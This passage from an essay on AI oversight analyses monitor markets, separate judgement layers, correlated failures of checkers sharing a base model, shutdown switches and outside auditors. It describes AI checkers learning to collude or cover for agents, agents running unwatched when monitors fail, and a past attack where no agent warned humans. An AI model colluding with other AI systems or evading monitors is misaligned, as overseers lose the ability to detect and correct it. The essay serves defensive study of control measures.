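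Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They warn that a network of limited agents could reach general intelligence even if no single agent had it, and that this might go unrecognised for a while. They propose that agents trade services in a controlled market. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a record of transactions would let investigators trace harm back through a chain of agents. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if, for example, the number of transactions suddenly jumped.

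They see an important advantage in this design because overseers can regulate visible transactions between agents more easily than the hidden reasoning of a single powerful system. But the advantage lasts only while the agents' important dealings go through the market, and each agent's own reasoning may be just as opaque as before.

Agents would also deposit money before doing risky work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found they had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent's owner could gain $500 each time it cheats, and the overseer catches one in four attempts. The deposit must exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the overseer catches only one in 100, because it has the same blind spots as the agent, the deposit must exceed $50,000, so financial penalties can't make up for a check that rarely works.

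Tomašev and colleagues say their layers of defence would be sufficiently robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. They also say that agents may be copies of one base model, which would help them coordinate and reduce misalignment within the group. But copies may also make the same mistakes and find it easier to collude, which could make the layers' failures correlated.

The market itself may have single points of failure. The proposal includes a central directory of agents' identities, and anyone who corrupted it might give a banned agent a new name. AI judges would decide whether agents had fulfilled complicated contracts. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply these judges and test them strictly. This is sensible, but bodies with different names are not necessarily independent.

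### Should the judge be separate?

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that whatever judges an AI system must be structurally separate from it. In Sawaf's view, an AI company that judges its own model isn't governing it, just as a football team that referees its own match isn't refereeing. If the judge and the model share a system, a fault that makes the model drift can make the judge drift too. Even a perfect internal judge could not prove to outsiders that it was working.

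The last point is convincing, because even if a company's internal monitor is excellent, the public can't know this when only the company can examine it. But Sawaf goes too far in concluding that such arrangements cannot count as governance. An internal monitor that stops half of all harmful actions makes people safer, even if we don't call it governance.

Sawaf proposes an outside judgement layer that checks everything passing between the AI system and its users. The company would not be allowed to produce, host or maintain the layer, which would answer to someone else. It would work at the same speed as the AI, and its decisions would be open to inspection. Sawaf presents this as an architectural argument and leaves testing for later.

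The design has two weaknesses. First, if every message passes through one layer, that layer is a single point of failure. Any danger it misses reaches the user, and if it breaks down, the service either stops or runs unprotected. Second, legal separation makes the layer freer to report faults but no better at detecting them, and the layer could still run on the same base model as the system it checks.

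Sawaf criticises regulators for seeing only an AI system's outputs and not its internal processes. The proposed layer has access to inputs, responses and actions, which is more than most regulators see, but these don't reveal everything that happens inside the model. The layer would also have to cover the agents that companies use internally, where there may be no outside user to protect.

### What do the checks share?

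A company that buys monitors from ten suppliers may have only two separate checks if five of the monitors run on one base model and five on another. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of faults, and monitors on the same model always miss the same ones. The ten together will miss 1% of faults if the two models' misses are independent, and more if the models tend to miss the same faults. Using different base models may not be enough, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

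Shared parts differ in how easily people would notice a failure:

| What the checks share | What could go wrong together | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | All miss the same kind of fault | Often not |
| Training data | Different models learn the same mistake | Often not |
| Chips | A shortage stops them, or a defect corrupts their results | A shortage, yes; a subtle defect, perhaps not |
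| Cloud provider | An outage stops them, or an intruder alters them | An outage, yes; an intruder, perhaps not |
| Funding | All avoid findings that would upset the funder | Rarely |
| Stop mechanism | No alarm leads to a halt | Only in a drill or an emergency |

A failure that everyone notices is usually less dangerous than a silent one, provided the overseen system stops when its monitors do. One advantage of running an agent and its monitor on the same cloud is that an outage will probably stop both. If they run on separate clouds, the monitor might go down while the agent keeps running unwatched. But an intruder who controlled a shared cloud could interfere with both, so the better choice depends on which risk is greater.

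A checker can also cause a shared failure. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. These organisations had separate managers and networks, but they had installed the same security software.

Some dependence is hard to avoid. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Google also develops competing models. These links are a reason to ask who would lose money if a bad report about one of these companies came out, though they don't prove that another company would suppress it.

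### Collusion without a conspiracy

Checkers collude when they cover for one another because doing so serves some goal, whereas shared mistakes need no motive. Collusion doesn't require a secret agreement. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by reacting to the market. Similarly, two AI reviewers that checked each other's work might gradually learn to be lenient if training rewarded each of them when its own work passed review.

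One defence is to choose reviewers at random, which makes it hard for checkers to know who will review them. Suppose a company has 20 monitors, and four of them would cover for a particular agent. If the company chooses two at random for each task, the chance that both are among the four is 4/20 × 3/19, or about 3%. If it always uses the same two, both might be among the four, and then the agent would never face an honest monitor. Random choice does not help, though, if all 20 monitors are copies of a model that would cover for the agent.

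Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns in who deals with whom, such as circular payments. Overseers can also limit private communication between checkers. This makes it harder for checkers to reach agreements, but it would do little about leniency that each checker learned separately.

Another approach is to reward checkers for reporting collusion. Rahman mentions the US Justice Department's policy of granting immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to come forward. Developers could try training AI checkers to report a partner that proposes a deal. They would need to reward only reports they could verify, or the checkers might learn to invent them. The same incentive to invent reports drives up the fines in Strulovici's chain. Such training is needed, because investigators of the Hugging Face attack found no agent that had warned a person about the others.

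### One switch and six auditors

Many separate checks may still depend on one shutdown system. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Central control helps in an emergency because staff don't have to work out which team runs which agent. But if the central system failed, alarms from any number of monitors might achieve nothing.

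A second way of stopping the agents, such as cutting their network access from separate equipment, would make this less likely. If each method failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000. The company would have more accidental halts, since either method could stop the work by mistake. The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and a thousand agents that each take one action a second could take 35,000 more actions in that time. A faster switch would save at most those 35 seconds, which would hardly matter if the monitors took an hour to notice a problem.

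Outside auditors could check such a system. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

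These commitments cover much less than the rules for financial audits:

| | Audit of a US public company | Audit under the AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | A committee of independent directors | The AI company |
| Who pays? | The company | The AI company |
| Who inspects the auditor? | The oversight board, supervised by the SEC | The commitments name nobody |
| Who sets the standards? | The board, with SEC approval | Each company sets internal standards for its controls |
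| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |

Payment alone doesn't distinguish the two, because public companies also pay their auditors. Sawaf cites financial auditing as a model of structural separation, but that separation depends on other safeguards, including the independent committee, the limits on consulting and the inspections. An AI company's independent board committee could also choose the auditor, though Stan reports only that it is to review compliance. Stan also notes that the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

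All six companies could hire the same auditor, or different auditors that use the same AI model to read the records. An auditor might even have to use the audited company's model, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did at OpenAI. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. That body could also plant known faults in the records and see which auditors find them.

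Congress could require something like this. A June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. A law would stop companies from dropping out when an audit became inconvenient, but it would work only if the inspectors had enough access and skill to judge the auditors' work.

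### How to recognise one check repeated

The most direct test is to see whether the checkers miss different things. Suppose five checkers each miss 100 out of 1,000 planted faults, and 50 of those faults get past all five. Two independent checkers of the same quality would together miss only about ten, so the five are worth less than two. A rough formula gives the equivalent number of independent checkers:

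n = log(share missed by all) / log(share missed by each)

Here it is log(0.05) / log(0.1), or about 1.3. It would be 1 if the five were copies that always missed the same faults.

The rate at which checkers disagree in everyday use also helps show whether they make the same mistakes. If two checkers are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they should disagree on 18% of cases. If they disagree on only 2%, they are both wrong on 9% of cases, so they share nine-tenths of their errors. Near-constant agreement may therefore be a weakness, unless the company using the checkers knows that they are almost always right.

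The company should also trace each checker's suppliers and income, including those of the firms behind it. It is a bad sign if one party can dismiss every checker, or if every alarm must pass through the same manager. Each checker needs an alarm channel like Stafford Beer's, which takes a serious warning straight to a person outside the group. Some of the evidence should come from people who don't depend on the checkers, such as customers who have lost money or companies whose computers an agent has entered.

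A drill can then test directly for a single point of failure. The organisers disable one part at a time, or make it approve everything, and check whether the remaining parts still catch planted faults and stop the system. The parts tested should include the base model, the cloud account, the shared log and the halt system, as well as the individual monitors. To test a shared base model, the organisers make every monitor that uses it approve everything at the same time. If the planted faults then get through, the arrangement has a single point of failure, however many suppliers are involved.

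The same people shouldn't always run the drill. If the company's own safety team chooses every fault, the drill will test only for dangers the team has already imagined. Several auditors could take turns planting faults for the others and publish what each one missed. Each could then build its reputation by finding a weakness the others had overlooked, which is the kind of incentive that led Hurwicz's officials to set up their sting.
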